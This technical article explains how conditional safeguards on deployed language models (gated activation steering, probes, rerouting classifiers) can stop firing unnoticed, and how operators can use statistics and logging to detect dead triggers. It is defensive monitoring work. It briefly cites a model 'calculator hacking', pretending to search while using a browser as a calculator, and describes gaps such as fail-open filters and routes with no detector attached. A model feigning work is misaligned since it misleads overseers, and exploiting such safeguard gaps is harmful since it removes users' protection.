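# Measuring how often triggers fire on live traffic, and finding the ones that never do

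## How a conditional intervention works and how it can stop working unnoticed

Companies that offer large language models to the public add safeguards to them. Many of these safeguards are conditional, meaning they act only when an automatic check comes out positive. The action may be a refusal, a hand-over to a less capable model, or a small change to the numbers inside the model while it writes. Operators like conditional safeguards because one that acts on every request also worsens the responses to harmless requests, which make up nearly all of the traffic. But a conditional safeguard can break, or never work in the first place, without anyone noticing, because a month without an intervention may mean either that nobody asked for anything harmful or that the check is broken.

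A trigger consists of a detector, a threshold and an action, joined so that the action happens only when the detector's score passes the threshold. The detector can be a written rule, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or a probe, which is a small model that reads the hidden states, the internal numerical representations that the language model computes at each of its layers. Whatever the parts, each request goes through the same chain:

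1. The request reaches the detector.
2. The detector gives it a score.
3. The software compares the score with the threshold.
4. If the score passes, the action runs.
5. The system records the event.

### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of gating changes to a model's hidden states, in a method called CAST. Plain steering, which came earlier, adds a fixed vector to the hidden state on every request. To get a vector for refusal, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions, paired each with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, and recorded the hidden states. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the two groups differ most, which they call the behaviour vector. With this vector added on every request, Hermes 2 Pro, an open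 model with 8 billion parameters, refused 98% of harmful test prompts but also 91.8% of harmless ones.

CAST therefore adds a condition vector, which comes out of the same procedure applied to prompts: 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts on one side, ordinary instructions on the other. The update at a given layer is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, p)) · α · v

where h is the hidden state, v the behaviour vector, α the strength of the push, and p the projection of h onto the condition vector c, that is, p = ((c·h)/(c·c)) c. The function sim is cosine similarity. Worked through, sim(h, p) equals |c·h| / (|c||h|), the cosine of the angle between h and c with its sign dropped, so it runs from 0 (no alignment) to 1. (In practice Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a tanh function, which they found more predictable.) The function f is a plain switch: 1 if the similarity passes a threshold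 θ, 0 if it does not.

"Passes" can mean above or below the threshold, depending on the layer. On Hermes 2 Pro, the harmfulness condition holds when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. The software checks this once, during the first pass over the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds the behaviour vector for every token that follows. A grid search picks the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that give the best F1 score on the training prompts, which balances misses against false alarms. With conditional steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones, compared with 19.3% and 1.0% without steering.

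Lee and colleagues warn that the method is "highly sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters", meaning these three settings, and that a threshold set too high may fail to activate when it should. Useful thresholds also differ between models. They lay between 0.0 and 0.1 on Hermes 2 Pro, while the harmfulness condition on Zephyr, another open model, worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. If an engineer copied Zephyr's setting (fire above 0.558) to the hate-speech condition on Hermes 2 Pro, whose working threshold is 0.029, the trigger would very probably never fire again. The Hermes harmfulness condition fires *below* its threshold, so the same number would probably make it fire on nearly everything. The direction is just as easy to get wrong. In the released code, "smaller" means that the threshold is smaller than the similarity, and anyone who reads it the other way round steers exactly the wrong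 requests.

Later methods refine the gate. AdaSteer varies the steering strength, and DSAS uses a probe to scale it continuously. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds further gates on single components of the hidden state. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) puts a classifier in front, so that only requests about shutdown can trigger steering.

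### Probes that refuse and classifiers that reroute

Steering is only one possible action. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian et al., 2025) presents SafeSwitch, a system that uses two probes on the hidden states. One estimates the probability that the instruction is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply with it. If the product of the two exceeds 0.5, the system switches on a "refusal head", an extra set of weights at the model's last stage that raises the probability of refusing words. Otherwise the original model continues unchanged. Multiplying the probabilities makes the gate stricter than the 0.5 threshold suggests, because two estimates of 0.7 give a product of 0.49, which leaves the refusal head off.

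*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests that would help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system can run some mitigation "instead of naively continuing generation". Kramár et al. also tested a cascade in which a larger language model gives a second opinion only when the score falls in an uncertain middle band. A harmful request that scores below the band passes without a second opinion.

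Other triggers send the request to a different model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers alongside its model Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier fires, it sends the user's request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. *Cyber Safety*, from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which automated monitors route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic has also used steering in a commercial product. According to the system card passage in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Fable 5 launched with steering vectors among the methods for one safeguard that users would not see. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make that safeguard visible.

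### Where the chain breaks

Some traffic can bypass the detector entirely. CAST checks only the prompt, so it never checks whether a reply turns harmful halfway through, and Kramár and colleagues likewise studied only probes on the input. Accidental gaps are worse than these documented design limits. For example, an engineer might open a second entry point to the service, or move customers to a new model version, and forget to attach the detector. Anthropic states on its support pages that its classifiers run on every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. To verify a statement like that, an operator needs to count both eligible requests, which the trigger is meant to check, and evaluated requests, on which the detector ran and returned a score.

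The detector may also crash or time out. The software around it must then either hold the request back ("fail closed") or let it pass ("fail open"). OpenAI advises developers whose systems take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when review is unavailable. A chat service that has to answer within seconds has a reason to fail open. The failure is especially hard to notice if the code returns a score of zero on error, because the request then looks as if the detector evaluated it and found it harmless.

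Scores can change while the threshold stays fixed. A new model version computes different hidden states, so a condition vector from the old version may not be useful in the new one. Users and their requests also change. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Even within one model, the right threshold depends heavily on how one finds it. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Lee and colleagues used thresholds between 0.012 and 0.034 for five single-topic conditions, at layers 3 to 7. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, ran the same search on that model for harmfulness in general and got a threshold of 0.25 at layer 13.

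The action can also fail after the score passes, because somebody set the steering strength to zero during a test or the model that should take over is offline. Lee and colleagues describe a weaker version of this fault, cautioning that an imperfect refusal vector may fail to produce a refusal even when the condition holds. A count of refusals alone doesn't show whether the gate or the action failed, but their figures with and without the gate do. When they added the vector to every prompt on Danube 3, with no gate, the model refused only 77.1% of the harmful ones. With the gate it refused 69.8%, so the action accounts for most of the harmful prompts that got through. Hermes 2 Pro refused 98.0% without the gate and 83.3% with it, so there the gate accounts for most of the loss.

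The last step is recording that the trigger fired. If the logging call fails, the trigger still fires and acts correctly, but the counter stays at zero. This fault harms users the least, but it makes the count useless as evidence, so it is worth ruling out before interpreting a count of zero.

### What a count of zero can mean

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers. A service evaluates 100,000 requests in a day, and we know with certainty which are true cases of what the trigger looks for and which are harmless.

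| | Trigger fired | Trigger did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 10 | 99,970 | 99,980 |
| All evaluated requests | 25 | 99,975 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of live requests that are true cases, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. Recall is the share of true cases on which the trigger fires, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The other five are missed cases. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which the trigger fires, here 10 of 99,980, or about 0.01%. The firing rate is the share of all evaluated requests on which the trigger fires, here 0.025%. It is the only one of the four rates that an operator can work out from a log, because the log gives only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the two rows above it, somebody has to know which requests were true cases.

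Researchers know this for their test sets, so they can report recall. The gate that Kwon and colleagues chose for Llama 3.1 had a recall of 0.765, so it missed nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts in the test set, in exchange for few false alarms. But roughly 39% of the prompts in that set were harmful. We can infer this from one of their gates on another model, Qwen2.5, which fired on practically every input and was correct in 39.4% of its firings. Live traffic has a very different mix of prompts, and recall alone is not enough to predict how often a gate will fire in service.

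Suppose the bottom row reads 0 and 100,000. The trigger may be working correctly on a day when no true cases came in. Or it may be a dead trigger, one that cannot fire on any live request because of a missing connection or an impossible threshold. The remaining possibility is a live trigger that misses the cases present. It would fire on the engineer's own test prompt, and perhaps on many others, but the day's twenty real cases were in another language or deep inside a long document, and scored too low. Kwon and colleagues saw something close to this in Latent Guard, a method that compares each request with typical harmful and harmless examples. It left many adversarial harmful prompts unsteered.

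At the false positive rate in the table, a working trigger would fire about ten times a day on harmless requests alone. If it never fires, that is a weak sign that it may have stopped working, even when there are no true cases to catch. This check doesn't help with a trigger that has a very strict threshold, because it would rarely fire on harmless requests anyway.

It matters which of these it is because each calls for a different response. A dead trigger needs an engineer to find the broken link. A live trigger that misses its cases needs new training data or a different threshold. If there were no true cases, the trigger needs no change, and loosening the threshold would only add false positives. The first two states are silent coverage failures, meaning that the trigger misses cases it was built to catch without any error or alarm. The states can also overlap. If a trigger dies in March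 and the first true case arrives in June, the failure does no damage until June, and the count is zero both before and after.

### Why the output looks ordinary

A trigger usually produces a visible sign when it fires. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a response field that marks the refusal, a second field that names the classifier responsible, and an annotation that appears when another model takes over. The Claude app switches models, or pauses the conversation if the user has turned switching off. OpenAI may show a message saying that the request needs additional safety checks.

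When a trigger does not fire, there is no visible effect. If f is 0 in CAST, the added term vanishes and h′ equals h, so the model computes exactly what it would have computed with no safeguard installed. SafeSwitch behaves the same way below 0.5, when the original model produces the next word unaltered. The user gets a fluent, normal answer. The operator sees a request that completed on time and without an error, or has no record at all if the system writes one only when the trigger fires. A harmless request that the trigger rightly ignored and a harmful one that it missed therefore look the same to both the user and the operator.

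When a gate fires on requests it should ignore, someone usually notices soon. When Kwon and colleagues applied CAST to Llama 3.1, the gate fired on harmless maths questions, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, a drop any operator would notice. Users also complain about false positives. Anthropic invites feedback on its biology classifiers, and reports that its August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. But users don't complain when the gate misses a forbidden request, because they got what they asked for.

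## Theory: what a count of zero can and cannot show

With no complaints to go on, an operator has to start from the firing rate in the log, which combines the other three rates. Among evaluated requests,

r = b·s + (1 − b)·f

where r is the firing rate, b the base rate, s the recall and f the false-positive rate. The first term is the share of requests that are true cases and set off the trigger. The second is the share that are harmless and set it off anyway. On the invented day in the table above, the first term is 0.0002 × 0.75 = 0.00015 and the second is about 0.0001, which together make 25 firings in 100,000 requests.

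Any firing rate above zero is consistent with infinitely many combinations of b, s and f. A rate of exactly zero would narrow the possibilities, because both terms would have to be zero. But a log covers only a finite number of requests, so a log with no firings can't establish that the rate is exactly zero. A trigger that fires once in ten million requests will often go days without firing.

### The rule of three

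If requests are independent of each other, a trigger with firing rate r stays silent through n of them with probability (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with silence, set this probability to 5% and solve for r:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, so r ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After a million evaluated requests without a firing, the 95% upper bound on the firing rate is about three in a million. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no firings would be below 5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

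Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to AI agents that earn more autonomy after ten clean approvals. By that formula, ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

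The bound is an upper limit, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that using 3/n as the frequency of an unobserved side effect can make it look more common than it is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used (K + ½)/(N + 1) as a single estimate for behaviours with a count of zero, where K is the count and N the sample size. For zero in a million this gives half an event per million, a sixth of the rule-of-three bound. The bound is also a rate per request, so three in a million still allows up to 30 firings in the next ten million requests.

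More importantly, the bound on r constrains recall very little. Since r is at least b·s, silence implies that b·s is at most about 3/n. With a base rate of one in a million and a million requests, that gives s ≤ 3, which is useless because recall cannot exceed 1. Ten million requests give s ≤ 0.3, which would be alarming, but only an operator who knows the base rate can draw this conclusion. Silence can never give a lower bound on recall, because s = 0 always fits. It also cannot bound the base rate unless recall is known. A million requests with no firings imply that fewer than three requests in a million are harmful only if the trigger catches every harmful request, and that is in doubt.

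The bound also assumes that requests are independent, and they often aren't. One person may send the same question fifty times with small changes, or a company's software may send a near-identical prompt every minute, and the trigger will probably treat all of them alike. Suppose a million requests come from 20,000 accounts, fifty from each, and each account's requests are so similar that the trigger fires on all of them or none. The operator then has only 20,000 independent observations, and the bound is 3 in 20,000, fifty times looser than 3 in a million. Real traffic lies somewhere between this case and full independence. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of requests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per account and ρ is the correlation between trigger results within an account. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, a million requests count as about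 170,000 independent ones.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, gives a real example of how much the unit of counting matters. None of 20 physical components produced a false signal, which puts the upper limit on the false-signal rate at 13.9%. Counting the same result in finer units gives 0 out of 54 and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety verdict on the count of 20.

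A reported zero may also be a small number rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits what AI developers report about their evaluations, points out that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule is not an exact count. A dashboard that rounds percentages to two decimal places shows 0.00% for up to 49 firings in a million, even though a single firing would show that the trigger can fire.

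### Dead or merely rare

The rule of three treats the firing rate as unknown. To tell a dead trigger from a working one whose target is rare, an operator needs to estimate how many times the trigger would have fired over the period if it were working. This expected count, λ, equals n·r, where r is the firing rate calculated from the target's base rate and the working trigger's recall and false-positive rate.

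A working trigger stays silent with probability of about e^−λ, and a dead one stays silent with certainty. If d is the probability that the trigger is dead, judged before looking at the count, Bayes' rule gives

P(dead | silence) = d / (d + (1 − d)·e^−λ)

Put another way, silence multiplies the odds that the trigger is dead by e^λ.

| Expected firings if working (λ) | Chance that a working trigger stays silent | Probability dead, starting from 5% | Probability dead, starting from 1% |
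|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 89% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

So a silent month is little cause for concern if a working trigger would have fired once on average, but good reason to page an engineer if it would have fired five times. The third row corresponds to the rule of three. When three firings are expected, silence is "significant" at the usual 5% level, but for an operator who initially gave the trigger a 5% chance of being dead, it only makes a dead trigger about as likely as a working one.

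The 5% here is an illustration. An operator could get a better figure from its own records by calculating what share of the triggers it checked turned out to be broken. A newly installed, untested trigger should have a higher prior probability of being broken than one that fired yesterday. A single real firing shows that the trigger worked at that moment, but not that it still worked after the next software update, so the count has to start again from there.

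Kaur ran a similar comparison for safety benchmarks, where the zero is a count of harmful outputs. With 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench set, a result of no harmful outputs gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, where 1 would mean no evidence. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts with no harmful outputs are enough to shift the odds tenfold. Kaur concludes that null results become less informative as harm becomes rarer. The same applies to triggers, although for them a count of zero is bad news rather than good.

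The same problem arises in genetics. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* examines a screen for molecular markers of liver cancer that accepts a marker if it never appears in samples of normal tissue. A count of zero is expected for a rare marker even if it occurs in normal tissue. Using the 3/n bound as the test reduced the number of markers with a supported absence from 981 to 8. This evidence comes from outside AI, but concluding that a trigger never fires because we saw no firings fails for the same reason.

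A zero count is therefore close to meaningless without λ. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that an automatic checker for an AI agent system ran in enforcing mode for 12 days and never fired, so even its precision (the share of firings that are correct) was undefined.

### How false positives hide lost recall

Suppose a service evaluates one million requests a day. Its trigger has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and one request in a million is a true case. That base rate is low but realistic. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found disallowed extremist content in about one in a million GPT-5 responses.

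The false positives come to about 500 a day and the caught true cases to 0.9 a day, so the trigger fires 500.9 times a day on average, or roughly once every three minutes. If it dies, the silence gives it away almost at once. After 15 quiet minutes a working trigger would have fired about five times, and an operator who began at 5% should now be about 91% sure that something has broken. After half an hour the figure is above 99.9%. (This assumes even traffic. At four in the morning it may take longer.)

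Now suppose instead that the recall falls to zero while the false positives continue. Perhaps users have started to phrase the harmful request in a way that the detector doesn't recognise. The average drops from 500.9 firings a day to 500. Daily counts of this size vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √500, or 22, so nobody will see a difference of 0.9 on any given day. Over D days the shortfall adds up to 0.9·D, while the random variation grows only as 22.4·√D. A common standard is to raise an alarm when the shortfall reaches three standard deviations:

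0.9·D = 3 × 22.4 × √D, so D ≈ 5,570 days

That is about 15 years, during which the trigger would have missed about 5,000 cases that it used to catch. If recall had only halved, the test would take four times as long.

Even the 15-year estimate is optimistic, because it holds only if the operator knows the old average exactly and the false-positive rate never changes. An increase from 0.0500% to 0.0501% adds one firing a day and cancels the whole signal. Real rates vary much more than that. For the misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, the median variation within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. They measured model misbehaviour rather than false positives, but there is no obvious reason why false positives would be a thousand times more stable.

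The picture changes for triggers with fewer false positives. The next table keeps a million requests a day and a recall of 0.9.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Average firings | Silence needed for 89% confidence that the trigger is dead | Time for a three-sigma test to notice that recall is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 500.9 a day | 14 minutes | 15 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day | 5 days | 11 days |
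| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 days | 500 days | 3 years |

The trigger in the middle row is the easiest to supervise because most of its firings are true cases, so their loss becomes noticeable within a couple of weeks. The three-sigma formula is only rough with so few firings. The trigger in the last row is more precise in absolute terms and has a rarer target, and it could be dead for more than a year before a count of zero became suspicious. Unfortunately, a good trigger for a catastrophic misuse probably looks like this, because operators want it not to fire on harmless users and hope that almost nobody attempts the misuse.

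Firing counts therefore reveal dead triggers quickly when those triggers normally produce many false positives. They can't reveal lost recall in those triggers, or show soon enough to be useful that a very precise trigger for a rare target is dead. An operator who reduces false positives improves the service for users but, past a certain point, loses the easiest way to tell that the trigger can still fire.

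### Can forecasts supply the expected number of firings?

The Bayesian comparison depends on λ. For a trigger that fires hundreds of times a day, last month's count is enough to estimate it. A trigger that has hardly ever fired has too little history for this, so the estimate has to be based on something else. Several research groups have tried to estimate how often language models do rare things, which is a closely related problem.

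Williams and colleagues come closest to measuring live traffic. They take de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, have an unreleased model write the next response, and count misbehaviours with a grading model. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but they forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" (using a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search) per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Even a fivefold error matters. If the expected number of firings is five rather than one, the chance that a trigger that hasn't fired is dead rises from 12% to 89%.

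The method also provides too little data on rare failures, where an operator would need it most. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 sampled responses, their audit could reliably find a new type of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of responses, or about one in 35,000. This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound, because they required ten occurrences rather than one and allowed for up to ten new types. They acknowledge that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

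Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to see beyond the sample. Their idea is that a query which produced a harmless answer may still have had, say, a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful one, and that this "elicitation probability" contains information that the plain count throws away. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
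2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to shares too small for the test set to contain, such as one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Among other things, they forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, when that share was smaller than one over the size of the test set. With 100 to 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of thousands.

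A firing rate is also "the share of queries whose score exceeds a threshold", with the detector's score in place of the elicitation probability. So an operator could in principle score a sample of live requests, fit the upper tail of the scores and extend it to the threshold. But the tail of ordinary traffic consists of harmless requests that look slightly suspicious, so extending it predicts the false positives, f. True cases are a different kind of request, and their scores need not follow the same tail.

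*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the same weakness in forecasts of this kind, which come out too low when deployment contains a rare type of input that the test set lacks. A broken detector makes the forecast even less reliable, because its scores are wrong and a forecast built on them would predict the lack of firings that the operator is trying to explain. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, and they note that adversaries may adapt.

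In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) work with much smaller probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They start from the problem that a sample of n inputs nearly always contains no instances of an event much rarer than 1/n, so a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Their better method, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution q in which the rare output is common, then weights each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution. The weights correct for sampling from q, so the average is still correct for p.

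On models of one to four layers, with about 65,000 model runs per estimate, this method beat both plain sampling and extrapolating from the hidden states. But the weights require a known p(x), and nobody can write down the probability that a member of the public will type a given request. Wu and Hilton used artificial inputs whose tokens (word pieces) were drawn independently, and their rare output was a single token.

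Later work relaxes some of these limits and keeps others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering to make an unsafe copy of a model, samples from the copy and reweights the results. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. These are probabilities of a harmful answer to a given query, and they don't measure how often anyone sends that query. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next level of severity, and need as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from a distribution they constructed, and they state that their results don't estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

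For a trigger on a rare target, λ depends mainly on b, and b depends on what people decide to ask. Even a rate that OpenAI could measure directly changed between models. Extremist content went from 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 with the three later models that Williams and colleagues studied. Forecasting can give a rough λ for behaviours that already appear in samples of real traffic, and an operator should then use a range of values in the Bayesian formula rather than one. For anything rarer, sending known true cases through the live path is more practical, because the operator sets the number of cases and doesn't have to guess b.

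## Logging every evaluation and reading published firing rates

Every formula above uses n, the number of evaluated requests, and an operator knows n only if the system logs every detector run. Logging only the runs where the trigger fires uses fewer resources, but the operator then can't calculate a firing rate.

### What to record

A useful log has one row for each request that reaches the service, with these fields:

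| Field | What goes in it | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Yes or no, under the rules in force at that moment | A rule that leaves out traffic it should cover |
| Evaluated | Yes, or the reason why not (timeout, crash, no detector attached) | A missing connection, or errors that let requests through |
| Score | The number the detector returned, left empty if it returned none | A detector that gives everything the same score |
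| Threshold | The value and the direction of comparison | A copied or reversed setting |
| Versions | The detector and the language model | A detector trained on an older model's hidden states |
| Action ordered | Refuse, reroute, steer or none | A comparison that never comes out positive |
| Action carried out | What the system actually did | A steering strength of zero, a fallback model that is offline |
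| Segment | Route, language, product | A gap in one part of the traffic |

A code for the account and the conversation is also worth keeping, because the correction for near-identical requests from one sender needs it.

The count of eligible requests has to come from outside the detector, for example from the gateway that all requests enter through. If a new route has no detector attached, the detector's log has no rows for it, so coverage looks like 100%.

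Eligibility also varies by model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5 hands some requests about developing frontier language models to Opus 5, but Opus 5 has no fallback for them. A count of zero such fallbacks is therefore expected on Opus 5 but may indicate a fault on Opus 5.5. The same classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. If a fault cut off the attached files, a classifier would still return a score for the typed message, so it helps to log which parts of the input the classifier checked.

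Some detectors produce several scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each response. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Over a month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so roughly one in 110 escalations ended in a flag. For the other 94.5% of traffic, the classifier's score should be empty in the log because the classifier never ran. Keeping both rates also helps to locate faults, because if the classifier broke and passed everything, flags would fall to zero while escalations stayed at 5.5%.

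The "ordered" and "carried out" fields can disagree in either direction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper in this line of work, describes a program that offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on nearly any harmful question. In one report that looked like a success, the classifier had flagged the output, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. In a log of the classifier's decisions alone, the safeguard would have appeared to work.

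A trigger can also lead to a different action from the one intended. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide, describes what happens when a classifier fires and the fallback model is overloaded. The user gets a refusal, and a field in the response names the model that should have answered. This fails closed, so it does little harm, but an operator who counts only completed fallbacks would miss the firing.

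### When the filter is down

The log must distinguish "not evaluated" from "evaluated and passed". The two are easy to confuse on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models and runs prompts and responses through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. *Content filtering overview* explains that if this filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response arrives with status code 200, the web's code for success, and an ordinary reason for stopping. The only sign of trouble is an error object in the `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

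Code that checks only the status and the stopping reason will record such a response as clean, so Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object as well. But the name of the field containing the error has changed. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of the same documentation, calls it `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". If a developer's code looks for the old name and the service now returns the new one, the code will find no error and mark every unfiltered response as a pass.

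It is safer to mark a request as evaluated only when there is positive evidence that the detector ran. Azure's optional annotations can provide this evidence because they include a severity for each category, even when the severity is "safe". A request without the annotation counts as not evaluated, whatever the reason.

Confusing the two states also distorts the estimated probability that a trigger is dead. Suppose a working trigger would fire five times per million evaluated requests, and the log has a million requests without a firing. An operator who started with a 5% suspicion that the trigger was dead should now be 89% sure. But if the detector timed out on 800,000 of those requests, a working trigger would be expected to fire only once, and the probability that it is dead is only about 12%. The timeouts are still a serious problem, but they affect the detector's availability, and adjusting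 the threshold won't fix them.

Timeouts also don't affect all requests equally. A detector probably times out more often on long inputs, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts already did badly on long ones. An operator with 99% coverage may therefore be missing more than 1% of the true cases. Storing a zero in place of a missing score can cause the opposite problem, false firings. Lee and colleagues' harmfulness condition for Hermes 2 Pro holds when the similarity is *below* 0.048, so if the comparison used that zero, the trigger would fire on every error.

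### A healthy total can hide a dead segment

The next table uses invented numbers for one day on a service whose trigger normally fires on about 0.055% of requests.

| Segment | Eligible | Evaluated | Fired | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App, English | 600,000 | 599,900 | 330 | 0.055% |
| App, Turkish | 60,000 | 59,990 | 0 | 0% |
| API, standard route | 300,000 | 299,950 | 170 | 0.057% |
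| API, batch route | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 959,840 | 500 | 0.052% |

The trigger caught nothing in a tenth of the traffic, but the total still looks normal. With every segment working, the trigger would have fired about 555 times. The shortfall of 55 is 2.3 standard deviations, too small to set off the three-sigma alarm described earlier.

On the batch route, the detector evaluated no requests at all, so an engineer should look for a missing connection. The firing rate is zero divided by zero, and a dashboard that displays this as 0% makes the batch route look the same as the Turkish row. In Turkish, the detector ran on nearly every request, but no score passed the threshold. At the usual rate it would have fired about 33 times. Turkish users may send fewer suspicious requests than others, but even at a tenth of the usual rate, the chance of no firings that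 day would be under 4%.

Microsoft's 2024 documentation gives reason to expect gaps like these. It lists eight languages in which Microsoft specifically trained and tested its text filters (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and warns that quality might vary in others. Results may differ even among the eight. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a developer complained that messages were wrongly blocked much more often in French than in English. This is one person's unverified impression, but it is easy to check with a log that records language.

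Whether a filter runs can also depend on the route a request takes. Klymok (2025), another Azure customer, asked on the same forum why a custom content filter had no effect. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that Klymok had created and attached the filter correctly, and traced the problem to how the platform applies filters to requests that come through an agent (a program in which the model carries out tasks with tools). OpenAI states that its additional checks for GPT-5.6 apply only to certain models, and that ChatGPT would get them later than the API and its coding tool Codex. During that planned delay, an operator comparing those products would have seen a true zero for ChatGPT because the checks were not yet running there.

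The customer's own code can also keep the action from happening on some calls. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that there is no account-wide switch for the fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so each call has to request it. Retry buttons, regenerated messages and sub-agents often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. The classifier still fires on those calls, but the user gets a refusal instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. A retry button that omits the setting would therefore appear to have a firing rate of zero in a log that records only fallbacks.

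Finer segments can make zeros harder to interpret, because each segment has fewer requests. If an operator splits the traffic into 200 segments and expects three firings a day in each, about ten segments will show none by chance each day even if everything works. It helps to list the expected count next to each zero and investigate the zeros with the highest expected counts first.

### Two safeguards in Claude Fable 5

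Fable 5 is a useful case because Anthropic published firing rates for a visible safeguard and a hidden one at the same time. When it released the model on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said classifiers would check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If one fired, Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would see a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had set the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and it acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. For the time being, most biology and chemistry questions would go to Opus 4.8.

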